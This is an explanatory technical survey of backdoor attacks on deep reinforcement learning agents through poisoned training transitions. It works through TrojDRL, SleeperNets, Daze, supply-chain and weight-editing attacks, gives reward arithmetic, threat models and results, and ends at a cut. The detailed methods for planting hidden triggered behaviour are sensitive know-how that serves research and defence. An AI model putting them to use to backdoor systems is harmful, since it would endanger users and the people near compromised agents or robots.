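# Transition tampering: planting backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents by altering their training data

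## What is transition tampering?

Transition tampering is a way to plant a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, in a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to earn reward. An adversary alters a small share of the records the agent learns from. The trained agent does its job well until a chosen signal appears, and then it takes the action the adversary picked.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, trained agents on this game while altering at most 3 in every 10,000 training steps. In those steps they added a small checkerboard patch at the top of the picture and changed the rewards to favour the action "move right". The trained agents scored, on average, about as well as agents trained on unaltered data. With the patch on the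 screen, they chose to move right every time, wherever the ball was. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, had already done much the same with a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner.

### How the agent learns

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r. In Breakout the state is the last four images on the screen, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent can move left, move right, stay still or launch a new ball, and it receives a reward when it breaks a brick. Its policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes either the policy or the estimates the policy is based on.

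The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S and A are the possible states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state, and R gives the rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the game got there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return from step t is the discounted sum of everything that follows:

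r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a brick that breaks two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The value V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action, which is the average of the Q values weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than that average. Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. Moving left saves it and breaks a brick two steps later, while any other action loses it. Ignoring later rewards, Q(s, left) is 0.81 and Q is 0 for the other actions. If the policy moves left with probability 0.8, V(s) is 0.648, so the advantage is 0.162 for left and −0.648 for right.

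Actor-critic algorithms train two networks side by side. The critic learns to estimate V from the returns that follow each state. The actor is the policy itself, and after each stretch of play the algorithm adjusts its weights θ in proportion to the advantage, where η is the size of the step:

θ ← θ + η · Σ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. The recorded rewards are the algorithm's only evidence that one action was better than another, which is why an adversary would want to edit them.

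A transition is a record of one step of the agent's experience. It contains the state, the action, the reward and often the next state. The agent stores transitions in a buffer to learn from, and algorithms differ in how long they keep them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that most of the attacks in this literature must contend with, collects new episodes using the current policy, learns from them and discards them. It also limits how much one update can change the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q directly and takes the action with the highest estimate. It keeps old transitions in a replay memory and samples from them repeatedly, so a single altered transition can influence many updates.

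### From image classifiers to agents

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. The user tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest trainer must therefore keep the network accurate on those images while making it give wrong answers whenever an image contains the trigger. Because the user specifies the architecture, the trainer cannot add a second network that detects the trigger and overrules the first, and has to fit both jobs into the weights of one ordinary network.

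Gu and colleagues did this by adding pictures with the trigger and false labels. Their street-sign classifier classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limits, and it lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean pictures. After the network was retrained on Swedish signs instead of American ones, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

A transition in reinforcement learning records the action the agent took and the reward that followed, but not the correct action for that state. With no label to falsify, the adversary has to set rewards that make the target action look better than the other actions.

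Actions also have later consequences. A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change the next picture, but if an agent moves its paddle to the wrong side, the paddle is still there when the ball arrives. This is partly a problem for the adversary, because a false reward is only one term in a return and the true rewards that follow may outweigh it. The false reward also enters the returns of earlier states, where it can distort play that was supposed to stay clean.

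Once the backdoor is in place, however, the same chain of consequences can make it very destructive. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft with an average score of 244. When the trigger made it fire the main engine continuously, the average fell to −883, far below the −175 of an agent acting at random. Some tasks are less fragile. In their Pendulum task, the triggered agent scored −1,379, slightly better than random play at −1,410. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that in a bitcoin-trading task, the agent can correct a bad trade the next day and risks only one day's price change.

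The agent also produces its own training data, which makes poisoning harder. Someone poisoning an image classifier can add pictures of stickered stop signs to a fixed dataset. But an agent that has learned to avoid an action rarely takes it, so the adversary has few transitions containing that action to reward. Ma and colleagues note this problem for continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, where the agent may almost never take the exact target action. Some attacks therefore alter the action as well as the state and the reward.

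### The definition and its boundaries

Ma and colleagues define transition tampering as modifying the transitions that an agent stores, so that backdoor rewards link a trigger to a target action. A backdoor reward is the false reward in an altered, or poisoned, transition. Here δ is the trigger, δ(s) is state s with the trigger in it (a triggered state), and a⁺ is the target action. In Breakout, with a⁺ = right, the agent might record (s, right, 0) because it moved right and no brick broke. The adversary replaces this with (δ(s), right, +1). In another transition, the adversary might change (s, left, 0) to (δ(s), left, −1). The adversary falsifies the state and the reward but keeps the action the agent took, and the learning algorithm trains on the altered transitions as it would on any others.

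An adversary with access to the buffer can edit the stored transitions directly, and Ma and colleagues say that editing fewer than 1% of them may be enough. The adversary can also act while the agent is playing, by occasionally showing the trigger and changing the reward signal based on what the agent does. Both methods leave the same kind of record in the buffer.

Ma and colleagues distinguish this from two other ways to plant a backdoor. One is to change the agent's training environment. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) built two versions of a grid world with holes to avoid. The normal version rewarded the agent for reaching the user's destination in the top right corner. In the other, a trigger appeared at a random moment, and from then on the rewards favoured the adversary's destination in the top left. Training switched between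 the two at random, with more time in whichever version the agent was doing worse. The agent had a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier inputs, so seeing the trigger once was enough to change its route for the rest of the episode.

On a 19-by-19 grid with 38 holes, this agent reached the user's destination 93.7% of the time without the trigger, compared with 95.2% for a normal agent. With the trigger, it reached the adversary's destination 92.3% of the time. The backdoor also activated by accident on an empty 23-by-23 grid, where the agent walked to the adversary's corner although no trigger had appeared. Every trial on an empty grid is the same, so repeated trials count as a single failure. Yang and colleagues traced the change of destination to a few memory cells. When they changed the values of those cells by hand, the agent changed its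 destination but still avoided the holes.

The attack by Yang and colleagues closely resembles transition tampering. Rathbun and colleagues group it with TrojDRL because both attacks show the agent a trigger during training and give it fixed false rewards. It can be hard to tell from the buffer whether the environment was rigged or the reward signal was edited. The attacks differ more clearly in what the agent has to learn. Yang and colleagues taught it a second task that runs to the end of the episode, whereas transition tampering usually teaches it one action to take for as long as the trigger is present.

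The other alternative is to merge a second policy into the agent, and here the contrast is sharper. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, worked with two-player games between simulated walking bodies, such as sumo wrestling. They trained a winning policy and a policy that loses as fast as possible. To get the losing policy they reversed the sign of the game's reward and added a constant penalty c < 0 at every step, so that it maximised

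Σ γᵗ · (c − R)

They then recorded games in which a scripted player followed the winning policy until its opponent stood still, and the losing policy afterwards. A new LSTM network learned to imitate the recordings. This last stage is supervised learning and uses no rewards.

An opponent could now trigger the backdoor with its own body, without tampering with the victim's observations. The victim's winning rate fell by between 17% and 37%, depending on the game. Its losing rate rose by between 4% and 33%, and extra ties accounted for the rest of the drop in wins. The method requires the adversary to control the training from start to finish.

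An opponent's actions can also trigger the backdoor in attacks that don't merge policies. Ma and colleagues classify *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), like the grid-world attack, as a change to the environment. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a separate small network learns when the opponent should perform the trigger actions. Training penalizes the network for every step the opponent spends on them, because frequent triggers are easier to notice.

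### The adversary's two aims

An adversary who tampers with transitions does not write the policy. It controls only the decision problem that the altered data present, M′, and the victim's own learning algorithm does the rest. Rathbun and colleagues state the two aims accordingly. Let π⁺ be a policy trained on M′ and π a policy trained on the true problem M. The adversary looks for an M′ that meets both of these conditions:

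- Attack success: maximise E[ π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) ], the expected probability of the target action in triggered states.
- Attack stealth: minimise E[ |V_{π⁺}(s) − V_π(s)| ], the expected gap in value between the two policies in ordinary states, with both values measured in the true problem M.

The stealth condition compares the rewards that the backdoored and clean policies receive, but two policies can receive the same reward while acting differently. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the backdoored policy to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities as a clean one when the trigger is absent. If an attack meets only the stealth condition, a defender who monitors actions instead of rewards may be able to detect it.

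These aims distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is an input modified at the time of use to make an honestly trained network err. Gu and colleagues regard such inputs as bugs in honest models. The attacker often has to compute a new perturbation for each observation, and may need direct access to the agent's sensors to apply it precisely. With a backdoor, the attacker's main effort comes during training, and afterwards one simple pattern works in any state. To check that the pattern depends on a backdoor, researchers can show it to an honestly trained agent. Kiourti and colleagues require that agent to play as well as before, because otherwise the pattern may be exploiting a weakness that the attacker didn't plant.

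In their bitcoin task, Rathbun and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no signal in the observation as the trigger, because selling might have been the correct response to a false price. If the trigger had altered a price, the attack would have been closer to an adversarial example.

Other poisoning attacks make the model worse for every user. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a classifier miss a target class 99% of the time. A routine accuracy test would have exposed it. In reinforcement learning, some attacks change rewards or actions to teach the agent a particular bad policy in all states, which Rathbun and colleagues call policy replacement. These attacks use no trigger and don't change the observations. Because the bad policy is always active, the user has a fair chance of seeing it in an ordinary trial run.

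### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is how often, or with what probability, the trained agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. Ma and colleagues count the share of trigger appearances that produce the target action, and for continuous actions they accept anything within a small tolerance of the target. Rathbun and colleagues take an episode of ordinary play, add the trigger to every observation in it, and compute the probability of a⁺. The agent doesn't carry out the triggered actions in this test, so they don't affect which states it visits. In a live attack, a long run of triggered actions could lead the agent into states that ordinary play never reaches, and the success rate might then be different.

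Even an agent choosing at random among Breakout's four actions would take the target action 25% of the time, so Kiourti and colleagues also count how often an untouched agent takes it.

Benign return is the total reward that the backdoored agent earns on its intended task with no trigger present. Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so researchers rescale them. Rathbun and colleagues divide by the return of an unpoisoned agent and cap the result at 100%. Ma and colleagues use a scale on which random play is 0 and a target score for the task is 1. For example, random play earns −175 on the spacecraft task. If an unpoisoned agent earns 244 and the target score is also 244, a backdoored agent that earns 122 gets 50% on the first scale and 71% on the second.

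The poisoning rate, β, is the share of training steps that the adversary alters. Some papers report the maximum rate allowed and others the rate actually used. Rathbun and colleagues set a maximum of 0.03% on Breakout, but used only about 0.001% because they stopped altering data whenever the attack was already succeeding every time. Even a low rate can mean altering many steps, because agents train for so long. Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter only 0.025% of the training states, but that was 20,000 out of 80 million.

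## What must the adversary be able to reach and change?

To alter even a few transitions, the adversary must be able to reach them somewhere between the environment that produces them and the algorithm that learns from them. After deployment, it must also make the trigger appear in the agent's observations. Published attacks differ widely in how much of this they assume the adversary can do.

### The path of one transition

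Take a single step of Breakout in which the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. An adversary could interfere at six points:

1. The environment computes the next screen from the agent's last action. Whoever wrote the environment's code can change this computation.
2. The environment sends the screen to the agent. If the adversary adds the trigger here, the agent chooses its action with the trigger in view.
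3. The agent sends its action to the environment. If the adversary swaps "left" for "right" here, the paddle really moves right and misses the ball. This is a forced action.
4. The reward reaches the agent, and the adversary can overwrite it on the way. In some set-ups the environment sends the reward, while in others the user's own code computes it.
5. The agent stores the state, action and reward in its buffer, where the adversary can rewrite all three. Writing "right" over "left" here produces a relabelled action. The paddle moved left and saved the ball, but the record credits the save to moving right.
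6. The learning algorithm reads the buffer and updates the weights. An adversary who supplied the buffer's code can change what the algorithm reads. One who can edit the finished weights doesn't need the transitions at all.

The change to the state can be very small. Ma and colleagues use a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and one trigger sets a single number in the state to −4.8.

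In an inner-loop attack, the adversary alters steps while the game is running. It must decide as soon as it sees the screen whether to add the trigger, and must set the reward before it knows whether the ball will come back. In an outer-loop attack, the adversary waits until the episode is over and edits the record before the agent learns from it. By then the adversary knows what followed every state. The agent plays some steps with the trigger on the screen under an inner-loop attack, but under an outer-loop attack the trigger appears only in the records it learns from.

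### Who could have this access?

Kiourti and colleagues defined two adversaries for TrojDRL. The strong adversary can change states, actions and rewards, and represents a company that trains the agent for a client. The weak adversary can change only states and rewards, and represents someone who built or tampered with the environment where the client trains the agent. Because the client can watch that training directly, the weak adversary has to take more care to avoid detection.

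Neither adversary may change the networks' architecture or the learning algorithm. A client could check the architecture when the agent is delivered, but could hardly tell from the weights which algorithm produced them. An outsourced trainer would therefore have some freedom to change the algorithm, which TrojDRL does not use.

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues assume an intruder on the server or desktop where the agent is training. The publisher of a recorded dataset could also be the adversary, because an agent trained on one never produces its own transitions. In the BAFFLE attack, the publisher changes the stored states and rewards before the user downloads them.

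Some attacks need information as well as write access. According to Rathbun and colleagues, BadRL trains its own Q-network to find the states where the target action does the most harm. This requires a working copy of the victim's task, which they think an adversary is unlikely to have if the task is proprietary. The version of BadRL that optimises the trigger also needs the gradients of the agent's policy network, meaning how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. An adversary who built the environment already has the task but has no access to the agent's network, while an intruder on the training server might find both.

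SleeperNets estimates the value of each state from the rewards in the recorded episode, so the adversary needs neither a copy of the task nor gradients. The published algorithm does not use the task's transition probabilities, although a later comparison by Vyas, Caron and colleagues lists knowledge of them as a requirement. Q-Incept relabels actions that led to high returns. To identify those actions, the adversary must be able to read the true rewards as well as change them.

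The adversary can also insert a backdoor after someone else has trained the agent. Ma and colleagues distinguish injecting a backdoor during the agent's first training from injecting it through further training, in which the adversary downloads a released agent, trains it on poisoned transitions and publishes it again. The adversary doesn't need to break into the original developer's systems and controls every part of the further training, but it does need an environment to train in. Ma and colleagues used TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, an attack that searches for a suitable backdoor reward, in both settings.

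They describe further training as often cheaper and more convenient than starting from scratch, but it doesn't always work well. On their simulated robots, attacks after further training succeeded only 17.8% of the time on average when the agent used none of the seven training techniques they were studying. The adversary also has to work with some of the developer's choices. It can drop some techniques, such as limits on the size of the weights, with little effect on the agent's ordinary performance, but removing others, such as layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, can ruin the agent.

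### Does an outer-loop attack need more access?

Rathbun and colleagues claim in *SleeperNets* that an outer-loop attack requires the same access as an inner-loop attack. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) repeat the claim in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Q-Incept.

An intruder who can intercept every state and reward on the training machine can probably also reach the place where the machine stores them. An outsourced trainer can do both without breaking in.

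The claim fails for an adversary who only supplies the environment. This adversary can keep a copy of each episode but can't change data it has already sent, which SleeperNets requires. When SleeperNets poisons step t, it also corrects the reward at step t − 1, using rewards from later in the episode. By the time the adversary knows those later rewards, the reward for step t − 1 is already in the user's buffer.

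The same research group later drew this distinction in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), writing that outer-loop attacks often require malware on the victim's machine with direct access to its memory. Inner-loop and outer-loop attacks therefore need equal access only when the adversary is already inside the training system.

### An untrusted simulator that leaves the rewards alone

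Even the weak adversary in TrojDRL may have more access than a real attacker would. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robotics simulators, receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the rewards. A malicious developer of such a simulator could neither see nor change the rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for this situation. Now and then the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out, but returns the same state without the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. It also marks the states during this period so the agent can tell them apart from normal play.

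In the Breakout example, moving left to save the ball was worth 0.81, any other action 0, and the agent's ordinary policy 0.648. Suppose the target action is "right" and the trigger appears:

- If the agent chooses right, nothing moves and it plays on from the clean state one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.648 ≈ 0.58.
- If it chooses anything else, the simulator picks one of the four actions at random, which is worth 0.25 × 0.81 ≈ 0.20.

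The agent learns to choose the "right" action, although every reward it received was genuine. In the deployed game nobody intercepts the action, so the paddle moves right and misses the ball. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action in triggered states and is also the best policy in the clean task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, a mild condition for most tasks people want to automate.

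On three simulated MuJoCo robots, Daze had attack success rates of 92% to 99% while showing the trigger in 1% of steps. An action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. On the same robots, a version of TrojDRL had success rates of 20% to 66%, and a version of SleeperNets had 0% to 8%. But Rathbun and colleagues adapted both attacks to continuous actions themselves, so these low rates are weak evidence that attacks on rewards must fail in that setting. On four Atari games, Daze scored 98% to nearly 100%, about the same as SleeperNets.

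They also trained two camera-guided robots in PyBullet and ran the resulting policies on real machines. With the trigger in view, a wheeled robot that normally gave way at an intersection drove into the other vehicle, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The reported success rates for these tasks, 92% and 93%, come from the simulated training phase. The hardware runs show that the behaviour can carry over to real machines, but not how often it would.

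### An opponent that only plays the game

*Fox in the Henhouse* raises a broader objection to the earlier attacks, which is that an adversary who can already read and write the victim's training data would hardly need a backdoor. In its own attack, the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB), the adversary has only the access of an ordinary player. The user downloads a trained opponent and trains a new agent against it.

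The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps as the trigger. It then infers the victim's response from the changes on screen. If the victim performed the target sequence, such as standing still for four steps, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim collects real points from the game, and its learning algorithm credits them to the target sequence. Once the opponent has given away a set amount of reward, it plays to win again.

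In the game Boxing, the success rate against a victim with an LSTM reached 91.3% with a 3% chance of starting the trigger. The victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when triggers took up 30% of the steps. Victims with ordinary convolutional networks, which saw only the ten most recent frames, were much less susceptible, with success rates from 31% to 67% across three games.

The attack was also not always stealthy. A convolutional agent in Pong scored 18.9 without the attack, but 15.3 in trigger-free play after training against the malicious opponent at the 3% setting. At 1% it scored 18.8, and the trigger worked about a third of the time. The adversary must also distribute extra code with the opponent, because the opponent has to track its own reward and switch between policies. A user who accepts only a standard network file would not receive a working malicious opponent.

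### Compromised components and edited weights

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) studied what an adversary can do before and after training. Their first attack, TrojanentRL, replaces the buffer, the software component that stores the agent's transitions, with a malicious one. The malicious buffer alters observations and rewards as they pass through it, using a patch of white pixels in the corner of the screen as the trigger. The user installs it along with an otherwise normal training library and trains the agent as usual.

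Vyas and colleagues present this as an attack that needs much lower privileges. The adversary doesn't have to break into the user's systems, but its code, once installed, handles the same states, actions and rewards as an intruder would. The main gain is persistence, because the buffer plants the backdoor again if the user retrains the agent from scratch or even changes its architecture. Vyas and colleagues therefore call the attack robust against every defence based on retraining, but that holds only if the defender retrains with the same compromised component.

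The attack worked in only three of the six Atari games tested. The agent took the target action 97% to 100% of the time in Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% of the time in Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. In Breakout the rate was 29.9%, barely above the 25% expected from random play.

In their other attack, InfrectroRL, the adversary edits a trained agent's weights directly. This alters no transitions, so it falls outside transition tampering. The adversary picks one neuron in the first layer and sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside a small patch. It then chooses the pixel values in the patch that activate the neuron most. Suppose the patch has three pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and their weights are 2, −3 and 1. The strongest pattern is 1, 0, 1, which gives a total of 3. If the adversary adds a constant of −2.9, the exact pattern leaves 0.1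 and switches the neuron on, while a slightly different one falls below zero and leaves it off. Edited weights in the later layers amplify this signal until the agent selects the target action.

InfrectroRL succeeded at least 99% of the time in all six games and kept between 85% and 100% of the agent's normal performance. It needed no training data and only minutes of computing. This somewhat supports the objection in *Fox in the Henhouse*. An adversary who can replace the finished weights has little reason to tamper with transitions. Tampering makes more sense for someone who can influence the training data but never handles the finished agent, such as a dataset publisher or the maker of an environment.

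### Access by attack

The table lists what each attack requires during training or, for InfrectroRL, after it. The people in the second column are examples, since an outsourced trainer could carry out almost any of these attacks.

| Attack | Who could carry it out | What the adversary alters | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak | Maker of the training environment | States and rewards, step by step | Nothing further |
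| TrojDRL, strong | Outsourced trainer | States, rewards and forced actions, step by step | Nothing further |
| BadRL | Outsourced trainer | States and rewards, optionally forced actions | A copy of the task; the agent's gradients if it optimises the trigger |
| SleeperNets | Intruder on the training server | States and rewards, after each episode | The complete episode |
| Q-Incept | Intruder on the training server | States, rewards and relabelled actions, after each episode | The complete episode and its own estimates of action values |
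| UNIDOOR | Intruder, or someone who retrains a released agent | States and rewards, and actions where the target action is rare | Feedback from training |
| BAFFLE | Publisher of a recorded dataset | Stored states and rewards | A user who trains on the dataset |
| BACKDOORL | Outsourced trainer | The whole policy | Full control of training |
| Daze | Developer of a simulator | States, and which actions the simulator carries out | No access to rewards |
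| SCAB | Supplier of a trained opponent | Only its own moves in the game | A user who trains against it |
| TrojanentRL | Supplier of a software component | States, actions and rewards inside the buffer | A user who installs the component |
| InfrectroRL | Someone who republishes a trained agent | The finished weights | No training data |

The adversary also needs a way to present the trigger after deployment. To put a patch on an Atari screen, the adversary must be able to alter the agent's observations while the agent is in use. With SCAB and BACKDOORL, any opponent who knows the trigger can perform it. The robots trained with Daze responded to a trigger placed in front of their cameras, so the adversary needed access to their surroundings but not to their software.

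### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite concern the general software supply chain. One was a weakness in how Hugging Face, a public repository of models, handled renamed projects. Another was a malicious package disguised as a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a third was a 2024 vulnerability that let attackers run code remotely. These cases make it plausible that someone could slip a malicious component or model into a training pipeline, but none of them involved a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent. Rathbun and colleagues used Daze to stage crashes that are, to their knowledge, the first case of such a backdoor causing harmful behaviour on physical robots.

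## How do altered rewards tie a trigger to an action?

TrojDRL, an attack by Kiourti and colleagues, uses a simple rule to set rewards. The adversary occasionally adds the trigger to a state, then records a reward of +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it takes any other action.

Kiourti and colleagues first described the attack in 2019 and revised the paper for a conference in 2020. The later version covers one fewer game, but it explains the choice of rewards more fully and includes several failed attacks.

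### The learning algorithm under attack

TrojDRL targets an actor-critic algorithm that trains one network on many copies of a game at once. Kiourti and colleagues took the algorithm's code from Clemente, Castejón and Chandra's *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The network outputs both the policy and the critic's estimate of V. With the published settings, the agent plays 32 copies of the game for five steps each, learns from the resulting 160 transitions and discards them.

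Five steps are too few to show how an action turns out, so the critic's estimate stands in for everything later. If n steps remain in the stretch, the algorithm estimates the return from step t as

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹·r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ·V(s_{t+n})

and subtracts V(s_t) to get the advantage. The actor's update then has two terms:

θ ← θ + η · Σ [ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) + w · ∇H(π(· | s)) ]

H is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and w is a small weight, 0.01 in the published settings. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) found that the entropy term improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on one poor action. The term also helps an adversary who can't force actions, because the agent occasionally tries every action, including the target.

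### One poisoned step

Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training steps, spaced at regular intervals, which is one step in every 4,000. On each of these steps:

1. The game produces a screen, and the adversary paints a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the newest of the four images. At 84 by 84 pixels per image, this changes 9 of the 28,224 numbers in the state.
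2. The agent picks an action from its policy for the triggered state δ(s), and the critic estimates V(δ(s)).
3. A strong adversary now replaces the action. It forces the target action on one poisoned step, some other action on the next, and so on in turn. A weak adversary leaves the agent's choice alone.
4. The game carries out the action and returns a reward. The adversary overwrites it with +1 if the action was a⁺ and with −1 if it was not.
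5. At the end of the stretch, the learning algorithm computes the returns and advantages and updates the network as usual.

The algorithm works with rewards between −1 and 1, so both false values are within range. In Breakout, though, the agent only gains points, so someone who read the rewards might notice a −1.

The 2019 and 2020 papers are slightly inconsistent about which rewards the attack changes. One line of the main pseudocode changes the reward only when the agent takes the target action, so the other actions would keep their true rewards. In the text and the reward function of both papers, however, every other action gets a reward of −1, and Rathbun and colleagues state the rule the same way. Kiourti and colleagues also tried rewarding the target action without penalising the others, but that attack failed in Breakout.

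### Why the target action wins

Take a task that lasts one step, so that the reward is the whole return. In a triggered state, Q is +1 for the target action and −1 for the others. If the agent has four actions and at first chooses each with probability 0.25, then

V = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

The target action has an advantage of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and every other action has an advantage of −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. The update makes the target action more likely and the others less likely.

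Let p be the probability that the agent takes the target action in a triggered state. Once the critic has learned the average return, V = 2p − 1, so the advantage is 2(1 − p) for the target action and −2p for the others. As p rises, the average return approaches +1, so each reward for the target action changes the agent's behavior less and each penalty for another action changes it more. At p = 0.9, the advantages are 0.2 and −1.8. Training keeps pushing the agent toward the target action until p reaches 1.

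Suppose instead that the adversary forced the target action on every poisoned step. Each triggered state would then be followed by a reward of +1, and the critic would learn that V = 1. The target action would have an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the rewards would no longer reinforce it. The agent might develop some preference for the target action before the critic learned this value, but the poisoned steps would not strengthen that preference afterwards. Kiourti and colleagues explain that if a triggered state has a high value, every action in it looks like a good decision. The strong adversary therefore forces the target action on only half of the poisoned steps, and on the other half forces a different action and punishes it.

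The one-step case doesn't fully explain why the attack without penalties failed. If the other actions earned 0 instead of −1, V would be 0.25, and the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. These are half as large as before but still have the right signs. The policy is affected by the gap between the two rewards, which the penalty doubles from 1 to 2. The attack without penalties probably failed because a gap of 1 was too small relative to the later rewards in a real game, which the one-step case leaves out.

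Those later rewards enter the calculation as soon as the task has more than one step. In the Breakout example, moving left saves the ball and is worth 0.81, and any other action is worth 0. The target action is "right". With the trigger in the state, the recorded returns are:

- right: 1 + 0 = 1
- left: −1 + 0.81 = −0.19
- stay or launch: −1 + 0 = −1

If the four actions are equally likely, V is about −0.30. Moving right has an advantage of 1.30, but moving left also has a small positive advantage, 0.11, because it saves the ball. So at first, training also makes the agent slightly more likely to move left, which is the correct action. Once the agent moves right half the time and chooses evenly among the other three actions, V has risen to about 0.14 and the advantage of moving left has dropped to −0.33, so from then on training makes the correct action less likely too.

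The target action earns more total reward here because a wrong move reduces later rewards by less than 2. TrojDRL's schedule helps keep that loss small during training. The trigger disappears on the next step and doesn't return for almost 4,000 more, so the agent can usually steer back before the ball arrives. It never experiences the long run of target actions that the adversary will cause after deployment. Rathbun and colleagues later proved that the fixed rewards can fail in tasks where the target action loses too much later reward even with this schedule.

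### What forcing the action adds

The weak adversary can wait for the agent to choose a⁺, since a⁺ is already one of the agent's available actions. If the agent chooses a different action, the adversary can leave the trigger in place, because the attack also needs some penalised steps, as Kiourti and colleagues explain.

The weak adversary, however, depends on how often the agent already takes the target action. The network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the one-step case, the average gradient on an action's score is the action's probability p times its advantage, which for the target action is 2p(1 − p). This is close to zero if the agent almost never takes the target action.

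The strong adversary sets the mix of actions itself, so that half of the poisoned steps give a reward of +1 and half give −1. The critic therefore learns V = 0 whatever the agent would have done, and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. The average push on the target's score is then always 0.5.

| Probability of the target action, p | V, weak attack | Advantage of the target, weak attack | Push on the target's score, weak attack | Push on the target's score, strong attack |
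|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

Forcing the action therefore helps most when the agent would rarely choose the target action on its own. When the agent has four actions and its algorithm rewards exploration, the weak attack initially pushes it toward the target three-quarters as hard as the strong attack does, so one would expect the two to perform about equally well on a game like Breakout.

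Forced actions also have drawbacks. A user who logs the agent's choices could spot them by comparing the log with what happened on the screen. Rathbun and colleagues consider attacks that change actions easier to detect, and say such attacks produce more conservative policies.

### An attack with no target action

Kiourti and colleagues also built an untargeted version, which makes the agent act almost at random when the trigger appears. Their example is a self-driving car that starts to steer randomly. On each poisoned step, the adversary picks one of the available actions uniformly at random, forces the agent to take it and records a reward of +1, whatever the action.

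Suppose that in some state the agent would move left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.1, and that the critic's estimate for the triggered state is still only 0.2. Every poisoned step then has an advantage of 0.8, so the update raises the probability of whichever action the adversary drew. The adversary draws each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so the average push on an action's score is 0.8 × (0.25 − π), where π is the agent's probability of taking that action. This is −0.44 for moving left and +0.12 for moving right. The updates therefore shift probability from the actions the agent prefers to those it rarely takes, until all four are about equally likely.

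Once the critic has learned that V = 1, the advantages vanish and this pull stops. The targeted attack uses penalties to prevent this, but here the adversary wants an agent without preferences. The entropy term continues to push in the same direction.

In a real game, later rewards can work against the altered ones. The adversary replaces only the reward of the poisoned step, so moving left to save the ball still brings 0.81 later, which counts in its favour when the agent trains on the poisoned records. This effect is probably small in most Breakout states, because the agent can correct one wrong move on the next step. But it may be one reason why the untargeted attack needed more poisoned data. Kiourti and colleagues had to alter between 80,000 and 320,000 steps for the untargeted attack, depending on the game, compared with 20,000 for the targeted attacks.

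The untargeted attack would be harder for an adversary who can't force actions. If the adversary recorded a reward of +1 after whatever action the agent chose, the updates to each action's score would cancel out on average, leaving only the entropy term to flatten the policy. Kiourti and colleagues list a weak version of the untargeted attack among their threat models, but their algorithm describes only the version that forces random actions.

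In Crazy Climber, a game with nine actions, the adversary forced each action about 8,900 times during training. The trained agent spread its choices over many actions when it saw the trigger. Because the agent didn't favour a single action, the backdoor also evaded a defence that looks for a favoured action.

### Why ordinary play survives

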